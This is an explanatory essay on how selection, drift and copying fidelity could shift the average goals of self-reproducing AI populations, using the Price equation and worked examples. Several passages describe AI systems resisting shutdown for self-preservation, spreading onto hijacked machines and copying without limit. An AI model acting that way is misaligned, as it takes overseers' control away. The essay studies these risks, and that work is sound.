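# Evolutionary selection among self-reproducing AI systems and its effect on their average goals

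## What selection does to a population and not to its members

Selection among AI systems occurs when some systems become more common than others because they leave more copies or successors. The systems may differ in their goals, meaning the outcomes they steer towards. If systems with one goal leave more copies than systems with another, that goal's share of the population grows and the average goal shifts towards it. This can happen without anyone retraining a system or any system changing its goal.

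A present-day AI system is physically a set of files. The largest holds the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Other files hold the program that runs the network and, often, standing instructions and stored notes. Anyone with the files and a big enough computer can make an exact copy and run it next to the original. They can also change the copy first, by training it further or rewriting its instructions. An AI system with the right access can do all of this too. An AI system's successor is a system that it creates, by copying or modifying an existing system or designing a new one, and that takes a place in the population.

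A population is any collection of such systems one chooses to follow, such as the coding assistants inside one company or every running descendant of one published model. The obvious unit to count is the running copy, but Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, instead measures the computing resources that people allot to each program's descendants.

Biologists say a population must meet three conditions before selection can change it. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes the geneticist Richard Lewontin's statement of them in full. Members of the population must vary. The variation must be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members. Different variants must also leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions don't require genes or a struggle for life.

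In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the same conditions to AI. Agents could differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. New agents could resemble old ones because developers customise earlier versions, or because agents imitate other agents or design similar ones. More accurate or more adaptable agents would probably spread faster. Hendrycks points out that even when developers train a system from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, so the new system resembles the old one to some degree, which is enough for inheritance.

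Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient, but they are not always sufficient. Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon. A population has two large and two small organisms. The large ones have more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but one of the large ones has a small offspring. The next generation again has two large and two small members. All three conditions hold, yet the population doesn't change, because imperfect inheritance lowers the average size by exactly as much as the difference in reproduction raises it. An AI population could also stay the same if people copied systems with a certain goal more often but then retrained a matching share of the copies to remove it. Change is guaranteed only under the stricter assumptions that copying is exact, lifespans are equal, all members reproduce at once,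 and none enter or leave the population. These assumptions are an idealisation for organisms, but files do normally meet the first one, exact copying.

Fitness here means the expected number of working copies or successors that a system leaves, not its health, skill or worth. A system with an even chance of leaving none or ten has a fitness of five.

The idea of machines evolving is older than computers. In an 1863 newspaper letter titled "Darwin among the Machines", Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy both itself and its building instructions. By the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray had short self-copying programs evolving in a system called Tierra, where parasites appeared that used other programs' copying code. Theorists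 had meanwhile made evolutionary theory less dependent on biology, and the Price equation, a formula from the early 1970s for how an average changes between generations, makes no reference to genes. Hendrycks applied these ideas to present-day AI, arguing that competition among companies and militaries would favour selfish systems.

### Two ways for an average to move

For example, a company might run 100 copies of an assistant, of which twenty give some weight to keeping their own project going and eighty give it none. In each round, each system of the first kind leaves three exact copies, each of the second kind leaves two, and the company retires the old copies. The first kind makes up about 27 per cent of the population after one round, 65 per cent after five and 94 per cent after ten. By then the average weight on keeping the project going has more than quadrupled, although every file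 in the population is identical to one that was there at the start.

The same rise could happen without copying. The company could retrain all 100 systems a little each week, so that each gradually gave the project more weight. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call this kind of change transformational, and call change in the mix of members variational. Lamarck's account of the giraffe was transformational, since he thought necks grew longer over the generations because each giraffe stretched its own neck and passed the result on. The modern account of the stars is also transformational, since the whole population ages as every star goes through the same life history. In Darwin's variational account, giraffes already differ, some kinds persist while others disappear, and the population changes "without any successive changes in the individual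 members". Levins and Lewontin knew of no historical process other than Darwinian evolution that was variational.

Software histories usually contain both kinds of change, which are easy to confuse. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome acquired tabs, video and extensions, while users abandoned Internet Explorer until Microsoft discontinued it. The new features are transformational change when we follow a single browser through its updates. Users' move away from Internet Explorer is variational, because it would have shifted the mix of browsers in use even if neither program had changed. Explaining why the average browser of 2022 differed from that of 2005 therefore requires both the record of updates and download figures.

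If a company trains an AI assistant overnight and runs the new weights in the morning, nothing in the files determines whether one system has changed or a successor has replaced it. The Price equation gives the same result either way, because it requires only a link between the earlier and later systems, and Godfrey-Smith notes that this link can be persistence as well as reproduction. In both cases, the overnight change counts as a difference between a system and what came from it, not as a result of some systems leaving more copies than others.

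The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the best-known illustration of this distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). In his example, a classroom admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the room read at that level, but not why any particular child does. That child's reading level depends on teachers, parents and hours spent with books, and would be the same if a different rule had kept the child out.

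If a company tests fifty variants of an assistant and keeps only the six that refuse to give medical advice, the test explains why all its assistants refuse, but each one refuses because of its training.

The children in Sober's classroom are sorted but do not reproduce. Some philosophers use "selection" for the sorting step alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* cites Roberta Millstein's definition of selection as a discriminate sampling process, which leaves out inheritance. A lasting change in the average goal of AI systems requires both sorting and inheritance. Something has to sort the systems, and the copies or successors of those that remain have to share the trait they were sorted by.

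### Training and reasoning, which do act on one system

Training is the most familiar way for an AI system to get its goals. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls short of some standard, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. Repeated millions of times, this turns a network with random weights into one that can write code. Training changes a single system, so the change is transformational by Levins and Lewontin's test. However, they describe transformation as the unfolding of stages already present inside the thing that changes, as with a star, whereas the direction of training comes from outside the network, from the data and the standard.

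A copy of a trained AI system inherits the characteristics the original acquired in training. Training can therefore create the differences that selection among whole systems later acts on, and it can also erase them.

One can also describe training as selection among patterns within a single network. In reinforcement learning, the network makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and the update strengthens whatever patterns led to the high-scoring attempts, giving them more influence over the output than the others. This can be both a change in the mix of patterns and a change in a single system, just as a change in one animal can be a change in the proportions of its cells. The comparison with selection is loose, because patterns in a network do not leave copies that anyone could count. Also, where the training program can calculate directly which way to move each weight,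 it does not have to produce rival variants and compare their results. Either description concerns how one system's goals form and leaves open how many copies of that system there will be.

Selection also resembles reasoning about survival. A system with the goal of proving theorems may infer that it can't prove any after being switched off, and may resist being switched off for that reason. Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early statement of the argument that systems with very different goals would reach such conclusions. Hendrycks makes the point in passing in a story about competition, where he writes that many agents will develop self-preservation because they can achieve their goals only if they keep functioning.

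Selection and a system's own reasoning are easy to confuse because both can produce a system that resists shutdown. A single system with no copies or rivals could reason its way to protecting itself. This reasoning doesn't change its goal, since a system whose goal is to prove theorems protects itself so that it can keep proving them. Selection needs many systems and some rounds of copying, but no reasoning. If some systems happen to be hard to switch off, perhaps because they handle shutdown requests badly, and people therefore remove fewer of them, such systems will become common without any of them reasoning about survival.

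### Whether selection ever explains an individual's traits

Sober concluded from cases like the classroom that natural selection never explains why a particular individual has the traits it has. Philosophers call this the negative view, and the positive view is that selection sometimes does explain it. The dispute has run for four decades, and it bears on AI because when a system misbehaves, people will ask why that particular system has the goal it has.

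*Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) defends Sober's side with a more everyday example. Rose's preference for blue-eyed partners explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but it doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes. His eyes were blue before she met him and would have been blue even if she had preferred brown.

Thom and the schoolchildren existed before anyone chose them, but natural selection also affects who comes into existence later. Karen Neander built her reply to Sober on this difference. She argued that selection is cumulative because making one variant common changes which further variants can arise. Suppose a complex trait needs two changes, A and then B, and B arises in one of every thousand copies. In a population of 10,000 where only ten systems have A, the combination should appear about once in a hundred rounds of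 copying. Once selection has spread A to every system, about ten new cases should appear in each round, an increase that filtering a fixed set of things could not produce.

Selection seems to help produce new variants as well as sort existing ones. Godfrey-Smith separates explaining how variants are distributed from explaining how they came to exist, and gives selection a part in both. The botanist Hugo de Vries, around 1900, held instead that selection is a sieve that acts only after a new step has been taken and has nothing to do with the step itself. Among AI systems, a goal that would not have appeared in the first thousand variants may turn up readily among the descendants of a few successful ones.

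Whether it answers Sober is less clear. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, argues that selection is relevant to individual traits, but states the opposing view in a form that already allows selection to explain the *origin* of a type of trait. That view rules out only the further step of explaining why one individual has the trait. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, asks more carefully than most whether selection explains why organism O has an adaptation *rather than that same O* having some other trait. Sober says no because O would not have existed if selection had gone differently enough. In the simplest version, organism 1 survives and produces organism 3, which inherits its trait. Had selection gone the other way, organism 2 would have survived and produced organism 4, with the other trait. Selection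 therefore explains why 3 exists and 4 does not, but not why 3 has its own trait rather than 4's.

Bence Nanay argued that selection can explain an individual's traits when organisms compete for limited resources. On his account, an organism O has its trait because its mother lived to reproduce, and she lived only because O's uncle, who lacked the trait, died. Witteveen replies that if the mother had died young, O would never have existed, so it could not have had the rival trait instead.

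The reply assumes that O could only have come from its actual parents. Critics, including Mohan Matthen, have asked what justifies Sober's assumption. Helgeson argues that the critics have a question to answer too. If they hold that O could have been born to other parents with a different trait, they have to explain what would make that other organism O. Everyday judgements about "the same individual" rely on continuity over time. The person who might have walked to work is the person who took the subway because the two share a past up to this morning, but counterfactual offspring share no such past with actual ones. Both sides therefore need a theory of identity, and the critics have not yet supplied theirs. *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* (2025) attributes part of the deadlock to the two sides reading the original why-question differently.

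In the AI case, the disagreement is about what "this assistant" refers to. Suppose the assistant on a certain server inherited its goal from the file it was copied from, and that the server would now hold a different file if the company had favoured another lineage. If "this assistant" means the file, Sober is right, and the file's parent and its parent's training explain the goal. Customers, however, tend to mean whatever answers under the product's name, and they regard it as the same assistant from one version to the next. In that sense, selection does explain why the assistant has its goal, since the same assistant would otherwise have had a different one. An investigator who examines only the file may find nothing unusual in its history, even if it is unusual that 40,000 copies of it exist.

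Selection can also affect the traits of a single system, and this may matter more for AI than for animals. Tim Lewens described a trait that develops normally only if enough of an organism's neighbours have it. If selection keeps the trait common, then selection is part of the reason a given newcomer develops it. Witteveen classes this as a developmental explanation with selection in its background, which does not threaten Sober's view. That classification may be correct, but Hendrycks lists imitation and training data made by other AI systems among the ways traits could pass from one generation of AI to the next. If the most common systems write much of what later systems learn from, the makeup of the population is one cause of each new system's goals.

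### Goals that spread, and the wish to spread

A fitness-promoting goal is one whose holders leave more descendants than others do in the given environment, whatever the holders want for themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, which infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does not plan to have offspring, but flukes that had this effect on ants left more of them. Hendrycks likewise calls an AI system selfish when its behaviour helps it to propagate, often at others' expense, and he says explicitly that this requires no conscious intent.

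An assistant whose only goal is to please its user may spread to millions of machines because users keep paying for it. That goal is fitness-promoting even though the assistant does not aim to be copied. Conversely, a system that openly aims to make as many copies of itself as possible may alarm its operators, who delete it, leaving it with a fitness of zero.

Whether a goal promotes fitness also depends on the environment. Levins and Lewontin report measurements of how many immature fruit flies of several genetic types from a natural population survive at different temperatures. One type had the third-highest survival at 14°C and the lowest at 26°C, so which type was fitter depended on the temperature. The fitness of AI systems' goals can change in the same way. Eagerness to please users increases the number of copies where users decide which systems to keep running. It would have no such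 effect on hijacked computers without users, where a habit of seeking out unguarded machines might greatly increase the number of copies.

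## How the average goal moves: the Price equation, speed and chance

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 AI agents. Nine hundred are type A, which spend a tenth of their resources on a goal that does not help them copy themselves, such as cataloguing old maps, and the rest on copying. The other hundred are type B, which spend everything on copying. The number of A agents grows 1.8-fold per generation and the number of B agents 2.0-fold. All copies are exact.

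One generation later there are 1,620 A agents and 200 B agents. B's share has risen from 10 per cent to 10.99 per cent, and the average agent now spends 8.9 per cent of its resources on maps, down from 9 per cent. No agent has changed, and every A agent still spends 10 per cent. The shift is small so far, and its eventual size depends on how many generations follow and on what else happens during copying.

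### The Price equation

The Price equation splits a shift like this into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The derivation needs only shares and averages, and the version here follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012).

We sort the parents into types, numbered by $i$. Let $q_i$ be type $i$'s share of the population, $w_i$ the number of descendants each member leaves, and $z_i$ the value of the trait we are following. A bar means the population average, so $\bar z=\sum q_i z_i$ and $\bar w=\sum q_i w_i$. To follow B's share, we set $z=1$ for B and $z=0$ for A, which makes $\bar z$ the share of agents that are B.

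Primed symbols describe the next generation, grouped by ancestry. $q_i'$ is the fraction of the new population that descends from type $i$, whatever those descendants are like, and $z_i'$ is their average trait. If a B agent's copy came out as an A, it would still count towards $q_B'$, and it would pull $z_B'$ below 1. A type's share of the descendants is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness, $q_i'=q_i w_i/\bar w$.

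The change in the average is then

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum q_i'z_i'-\sum q_i z_i .$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ gives

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i).$$

The left-hand sum holds each type's trait fixed and lets only the shares move. Replacing $q_i'$ with $q_i w_i/\bar w$ turns it into the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$, all divided by $\bar w$. Statisticians call that difference the covariance. It is positive when high values of the trait tend to go with high fitness. The other sum holds the new shares fixed and lets the trait differ between parents and offspring. So

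$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w},$$

where E stands for the average over all parents and $\Delta z$ for the difference between a parent and its offspring. In words, the average trait changes by its covariance with fitness, divided by mean fitness, plus the transmission change. Transmission change is the average difference between parents and offspring, with parents that leave more offspring counting for more.

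In the example, mean fitness is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.82. The average of $wz$ is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2, and the product of the averages is 0.182, so the covariance is 0.018. Dividing by 1.82 gives 0.0099, which matches the change of 0.99 percentage points we found when we counted the agents. The transmission change is zero because all copies are exact.

The equation follows from definitions alone, so it cannot be wrong, and some biologists criticize it for this. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. He sees the equation as a definition of selection, not a prediction of where selection will lead. Frank likewise calls it an exact restatement of the total change, and accepts that it doesn't contain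 enough information to follow a population through several generations. The covariance in the next generation depends on facts about that generation, which must come from a model or from records.

The equation can also be used after the fact, to calculate the fitnesses and the transmission change from two snapshots of a population and a record of which system came from which. A company with good logs could do this for its own AI agents. Parentage is sometimes unclear, for instance when engineers merge two models into one. In Frank's version, each parent is credited with a fraction of the offspring, though someone still has to choose the fractions.

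The $w$ in the equation is the number of descendants that agents actually left, whereas fitness, as used so far, is the expected number. Gardner shows that with expected numbers the equation gives the expected change, free of chance effects. Drift is the difference between the actual and the expected change, and it arises because chance affects which systems leave copies.

### Twenty-one generations, then sixty-five

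If the growth rates stay fixed, each generation multiplies the ratio of B agents to A agents by 2.0/1.8, or about 1.11. The ratio starts at one to nine, and B's share of the population rises by only about one percentage point in the first generation. B agents outnumber A agents after about 21 generations and make up more than 99% of the population after about 65.

Selection works fastest when the population is evenly mixed, because with two types the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in fitness, where $p$ is B's share. B gains about one percentage point in the first generation, 2.6 points per generation around the halfway mark, and only a tenth of a point once it holds 99 per cent. A rare type climbs very slowly. Had B begun as one agent in 1,000, it would have needed about 66 generations to reach half (leaving chance aside), and from one in a million about 131. During the first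 forty of those generations, the average goal would change so little that an observer could easily miss it.

Selection depends only on relative growth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) with an imaginary "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because everyone benefits equally. In the same way, if a B agent discovered a trick that doubled the growth of every agent in the data centre, B's share would change exactly as it would have without the trick.

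For the same reason, a cap on numbers doesn't have to slow the shift. Without a cap, the population would pass 400 million by generation 21 and outgrow any conceivable hardware long before generation 65. Suppose the operator has room for 1,000 agents and deletes the surplus at random after every round. Random deletion removes both types in proportion to their numbers, so the expected shares are the same as without the cap.

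Yudkowsky warns against using correlation to measure the strength of selection, because the covariance in the Price equation can be tiny even when the correlation is perfect. If every B agent outgrew every A agent by one part in a million, an agent's type would predict its fitness perfectly, but B would still need more than two million generations to go from 10 per cent of the population to half.

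### Fisher's theorem

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, and if copies are exact the transmission change is zero. The Price equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}.$$

This is a version of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2², or 0.0036. Dividing by 1.82 gives a rise of about 0.002, so mean fitness goes from 1.82 to 1.822, and then keeps rising towards 2.0. A variance can't be negative, so as Harris notes, without mutation mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types are left. It then stops rising because the variance is zero.

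The theorem guarantees that populations get better at reproducing only if each type's growth rate stays constant while the mix of types changes, though people have often read it without that condition. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) gives a case in which growth rates change. Selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads, but then everybody has more selfish neighbours and average fitness falls.

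Selection could also lower mean growth in the data centre. Suppose the B agents' extra copying clogs a network that all the agents use, and every agent's growth rate drops by 0.04 for each tenth of the population that is B. B still outgrows A by 0.2 in every generation, so it still takes over. Mean growth falls from 1.78 at the start to 1.6 when only B is left, compared with 1.8 in an all-A population.

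Fisher's own claim was narrower than the popular one. It covered only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes directly, and he attributed the rest to deterioration of the environment. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him as thinking that the evolution of other organisms probably contributed more to this deterioration than changes in climate. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reports that Fisher protested in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. Frank compares Fisher's approach to isolating gravity as a force when the path of a falling body also depends on friction. Whether isolating selection in this way is helpful or misleading is still disputed, and Frank recommends understanding both views. I think the practical implication for AI populations is the same on either view. A goal can spread because it gives its holders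 an advantage over their neighbours, and still leave the whole population copying more slowly than before.

### When copies differ from their parents

So far all copies have been exact. Now suppose that 2 per cent of B's offspring are type A, perhaps because the company retrains every new agent to catalogue maps and the retraining occasionally works. B's copying fidelity, the share of its offspring that are exact copies, is then 98 per cent.

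In the first generation, selection still adds 0.99 points to B's share and transmission change takes away 0.22, leaving B at 10.77 per cent. As B becomes more common, the loss grows because there are more B parents whose offspring can revert, while the gain from selection shrinks once B passes the halfway mark. At 80 per cent, selection adds 1.63 points per generation and reversion removes the same amount, so B's share settles there. B's share takes about 29 generations to reach half, compared with 21 under exact copying.

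Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes a two-type model with the same structure, in which a fitter type produces less fit mutants that never mutate back. The fitter type persists if its replacement rate, meaning its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that are of the same type, is higher than that of the mutants. B's replacement rate is 2.0 × 0.98 = 1.96, against 1.8 for A, so B persists. The population reaches the same balance from any starting mix, whether almost all agents are A or almost all are B.

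In this example each extra percentage point of reversion costs B ten points of its final share. With 5 per cent reversion it settles at half. With 10 per cent its replacement rate is 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8, the same as A's, and its advantage is gone. B doesn't hold its ground at that point either, since its reverted offspring keep swelling the ranks of A. It drifts down from 10 per cent to 5 over about 90 generations and goes on falling. (The word "drifts" is loose here, as chance plays no part.)

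The point where the two replacement rates meet is an error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen introduced in 1971. Eigen was thinking about long genomes, where every extra letter is another chance for a copying mistake. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* describes his threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate. The same calculation works for B. If being a B agent depended on a number of separate settings, each with a one in 1,000 chance of flipping during copying, and any flip produced an A, then copying fidelity would fall below 90 per cent at 106 settings. At that error rate, an 11 per cent advantage couldn't maintain B if it depended on more settings than that, but a larger advantage or a lower error rate could.

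Bull and colleagues stress that crossing the threshold is different from extinction, because the fittest type disappears but the population lives on as another type. In the data centre, the agents would keep growing 1.8-fold per generation. The approach to the threshold is also gradual, although what lies beyond it is called an "error catastrophe". The calculation assumes that no A ever turns into a B. If even 1 per cent of A's offspring did, then with 10 per cent reversion B would settle at about 26 per cent of the population instead of vanishing.

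Fidelity can also matter more than speed. A type C that grows only 1.85-fold per generation but whose offspring never revert would beat a type B that doubles but loses a tenth of its offspring to reversion, and so grows 1.8-fold. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because mutants stay viable on a broad, low hill of fitness but fall off a tall spike. Harris cites virus experiments that support this. Among AI systems, the goals that become common need not be those of the fastest copiers, if those goals tend not to survive the changes a system undergoes between generations.

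Since files normally copy exactly, reversion in an AI population would have to come from retraining or redesign.

### Chance in small numbers

All of this treats growth rates as certainties. With 100 B agents at the start that is close enough. With one it isn't.

If the operator keeps the population at 1,000 agents by picking each round's survivors at random from all the copies, an A agent leaves one surviving copy on average, and a B agent leaves 1.11. But if the number of survivors per agent varies as it would under simple random sampling, a B agent has about a one in three chance of leaving none, and if it was the only B agent, its type dies out.

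Biologists say a type reaches fixation when it makes up the whole population. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright all worked on the chance of this between 1922 and 1942, and Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, built on their results. For agents that copy without sex in a population of constant size $N$, his formula for the chance that a type with advantage $s$ and current share $p$ reaches fixation is approximately

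$$u=\frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

(For organisms with two copies of each gene, a 4 replaces each 2.) For a single B agent among 999 A agents, $p$ is 1/1,000 and $s$ is 0.11, which gives B a probability of about 0.20 of taking over the population. The new variant therefore disappears about four times in five, even though it spreads better than the A agents.

Haldane's older rule of thumb puts the chance at about $2s$, or 22 per cent, which is close. *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) explains that his calculation assumes an infinite population, where a type can escape loss but never take over the whole population.

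A variant is most likely to be lost by chance while it is still rare. With twenty B agents, the variant has only about a 1 per cent chance of dying out, and with the hundred in the original example the chance is less than one in a billion. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* notes that a model without chance describes a variant's rise well once it is common enough, so the 21 and 65 generations above can be used without correcting for chance.

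The four-in-five figure depends on assumptions that AI populations may not meet. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of Haldane's rule, in which the chance of taking over is $2s$ divided by the variance in the number of offspring. Random sampling makes that variance about one. If the operator instead makes ten copies of one agent in ten every round and deletes the others, with B agents only slightly more likely to be picked, the variance is nine and the lone B agent's chance drops to about 2.5 per cent. Selection is weaker relative to chance when fewer agents produce most of the copies, and people often copy software this way, distributing one version widely and discarding the rest.

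New variants are much less likely to die out when the population is growing than when the data centre is full. If the population can double every generation and each B agent leaves two copies on average, with the same random scatter, a lone B agent's line dies out only about one time in five.

A variant may also arise more than once. If B arises independently ten times in a population of constant size, the probability that at least one of those lines takes hold is about 89 per cent. Chance therefore mainly delays changes that training or redesign produces repeatedly, but it usually determines whether a change that happens only once takes hold.

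Drift also spreads goals that do nothing for copying. According to the University of Utah's *Adaptive fixations* (2024), a neutral type's chance of taking over the whole population equals its present share, so a single new neutral variant among 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance. Even a harmful variant can take over if the population is small enough. One with an 11 per cent disadvantage has about a 3 per cent chance among ten agents, but effectively none among 1,000. When population size multiplied by the advantage is well below one, drift largely determines which goal becomes common.

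### Founders

An AI lineage's population may be smallest at its start. Suppose the company opens a second data centre and stocks it with five agents picked at random from the original 1,000, of which 10 per cent are B. The chance that none of the five is a B is 59 per cent. The chance that exactly one is a B is 33 per cent, and B then starts at 20 per cent, double its share in the parent population. Biologists call this a founder effect. B's share would still average 10 per cent across many new data centres, although no single one can start at 10 per cent with only five agents.

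In the Price equation, a founding is a round in which five agents leave many descendants and the other 995 leave none. The trait covaries by chance with the actual number of descendants, so the average jumps. In the example, choosing five founders typically moves B's share by at least ten points, about as far as selection moves it in the first eight generations.

Selection then acts on the goals the founders had. If one of the five was a B, B needs about 13 generations to reach half of the population. If none was, B never reaches half unless someone adds a B agent or a new one arises. Later population growth doesn't change this, because ten million exact copies of five founders still contain at most five different sets of goals.

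Founders also pass on their other traits. If the one B agent among the five also happens to refuse to delete old files, that habit will spread along with B even if it makes no difference to copying. It could reach 99 per cent of agents without giving them any advantage. A population that descends from a few original models will probably have many such traits, so how common a trait is provides very weak evidence about whether selection favoured it.

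### From generations to months

The Price equation measures change per generation, not per hour or year. In the example, B takes 21 generations to reach half and 65 to reach 99 per cent. How long that takes in calendar time depends on how often new systems replace old ones.

| Time between full replacements | B passes 50% | B reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 21 hours | under 3 days |
| One week | 5 months | 15 months |
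| One year | 21 years | 65 years |

The table doesn't include how fast the agents think, because speed of thought matters only if it shortens the time between replacements or gives one type an advantage in copying. If owners replace their agents once a year, the population goes through one generation a year, even if the agents reason a thousand times faster than people. Measuring an AI system's age in tasks or words doesn't change this, since a billion conversations between two replacements are still one generation.

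Most real fleets would turn over gradually. Yudkowsky suggests counting generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created. If the operator retires a random tenth of the agents each month and replaces them with copies in the usual proportions, B's share moves a tenth as far each month as it would under full replacement, and takes about 17 years to reach half instead of 21 months.

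A shorter copying cycle is itself a fitness advantage, so when types copy at different intervals, their growth has to be compared per week rather than per generation. If type A grows 1.8-fold every five days, it grows almost 2.3-fold a week and would overtake type B if B doubles weekly.

Replacement can also stop, if the available space fills up and nothing dies to make room for new copies. Yudkowsky imagines self-copying nanomachines that eat the whole Earth and then go through less than one more generation before the Sun dies. Replacement would also stop in a data centre that filled up and never deleted anything. If the agents in the example grow from 1,000 to a limit of a million, they reach it in the twelfth generation, when B is a little over a quarter, and B stays there.

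Yudkowsky concludes that significant evolution needs many generations of faithful copying and frequent turnover, which corporations, for instance, lack. He seems right by his own standard, which is whether evolution can build complex new adaptations. A commenter on the essay objects that a single step of selection can do harm. A nanomachine whose descendants lack a working off-switch would multiply without limit, and no complex new machinery would have to evolve first. The A and B example is closer to the commenter's case. B was there from the start, so no new adaptation had to evolve, and a few dozen replacements were enough to change what the average agent does with its resources.

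## Where inherited differences in goals come from, and how exact copying removes them

The data centre had type B agents from the start. If all 1,000 agents had been exact copies of one type A agent, copying would never have produced a type B agent, and the average goal would not have changed. Selection needs inherited differences, and much of Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is about how easily a population can lack them.

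Yudkowsky's essay responds to Perry Metzger's claim that limited resources, plus competitors able to pass on their characteristics, are enough to produce selection pressure, and asks how much pressure they produce. Corporations fit Metzger's description, since they compete, run short of resources, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die. But much of a corporation's character comes from its top officers, who can't be duplicated, so a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If descendants four generations on hardly resemble their ancestors, the effects of any earlier selection are lost. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage therefore lasts long enough to spread (768 generations in Yudkowsky's example), and a second gene that depends on it can then arise.

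Besides faithful copying, frequent turnover and many generations, Yudkowsky says cumulative selection requires substantial variation in both characteristics and rates of reproduction, and a lasting link between the two. A summary from the LessWrong wiki adds that there must be continuing sources of new variation, which is implicit in the other conditions because selection uses up the variation it works on.

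Two of these conditions are in tension. Inheritance must be faithful, but if it is perfect and nothing else alters the copies, no new variants appear.

### Replicators built not to evolve

Engineers who worried about self-copying molecular machines tried to make inheritance perfect. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up safety guidelines after a 1999 workshop in California. One of them says that a device carrying its own building instructions should encrypt them so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". The device has to decrypt the instructions before it can build anything. With a suitable cipher, one wrong bit in the encrypted version scrambles the whole decrypted text, so a device with a faulty copy builds nothing. This makes every mutation fatal, whereas some mutations in an ordinary genome are harmless or even useful. Manufacturing errors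 aren't inherited either, because the offspring receives a copy of the original instructions and not a description of its parent's body.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked why a checksum wouldn't be enough, meaning a short number computed from the instructions that changes if they change. Another commenter guessed that damage might break the check itself, leaving a device that could still work and reproduce, whereas a device with a broken decryption routine would have no usable instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a checksum version in which a mismatch halts construction or makes the device destroy itself.

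The same book collects other ways to prevent evolution. Merkle suggested in 1989 that designers leave out sexual reproduction, since mixing designs is a major source of new variants. Von Neumann preferred to give a machine step-by-step building instructions (a recipe) rather than a description of its finished parts (a blueprint). A change to an early step in a recipe can alter the whole machine, which suited him because he wanted machines that could become more complex. Freitas and Merkle therefore recommend blueprints to anyone who wants machines that stay the same. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes devices that build only what a central transmitter instructs them to and store no instructions that could mutate.

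Eric Drexler, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought that evolution in such machines would be hard to achieve even deliberately. Engineered machines are brittle, and most small random changes break them. Organisms tolerate small changes because they descend from a long series of small changes that worked. Freitas and Merkle note that machines designed by evolutionary algorithms would share this tolerance. Neural networks probably do too, since training reaches their final weights through millions of small adjustments. Engineers routinely round off a network's weights to save memory, and the network still works. So if anything prevents AI systems from varying, it will be the way people copy them rather than brittleness.

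### What an exact copy of the weights rules out

Ordinary file copying comes close to what the Foresight guidelines asked for. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At DNA's error rate, every copy would contain about 80,000 wrong bits. Computers avoid this by detecting and correcting errors as they store and send data. Anyone can also compare the cryptographic hashes of two files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, and a change to a single bit gives a different one. If the fingerprints match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. (A language model that carries out the copying itself may be less reliable, and Hintze has measured the fidelity of such copies.)

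A hash protects less than encryption does, because it reveals a fault only if someone checks. A network with one flipped bit will usually run much as before, so an unchecked fault could pass to its descendants. How far such faults accumulate depends on which version is copied. Freitas and Merkle report a classification by Pavel Luksha that separates near-copies of an original ancestor from near-copies of the immediate parent. Faults and edits accumulate over generations if each agent copies itself, but if the data centre starts every new agent from one master file, a fault in a running agent disappears with that agent.

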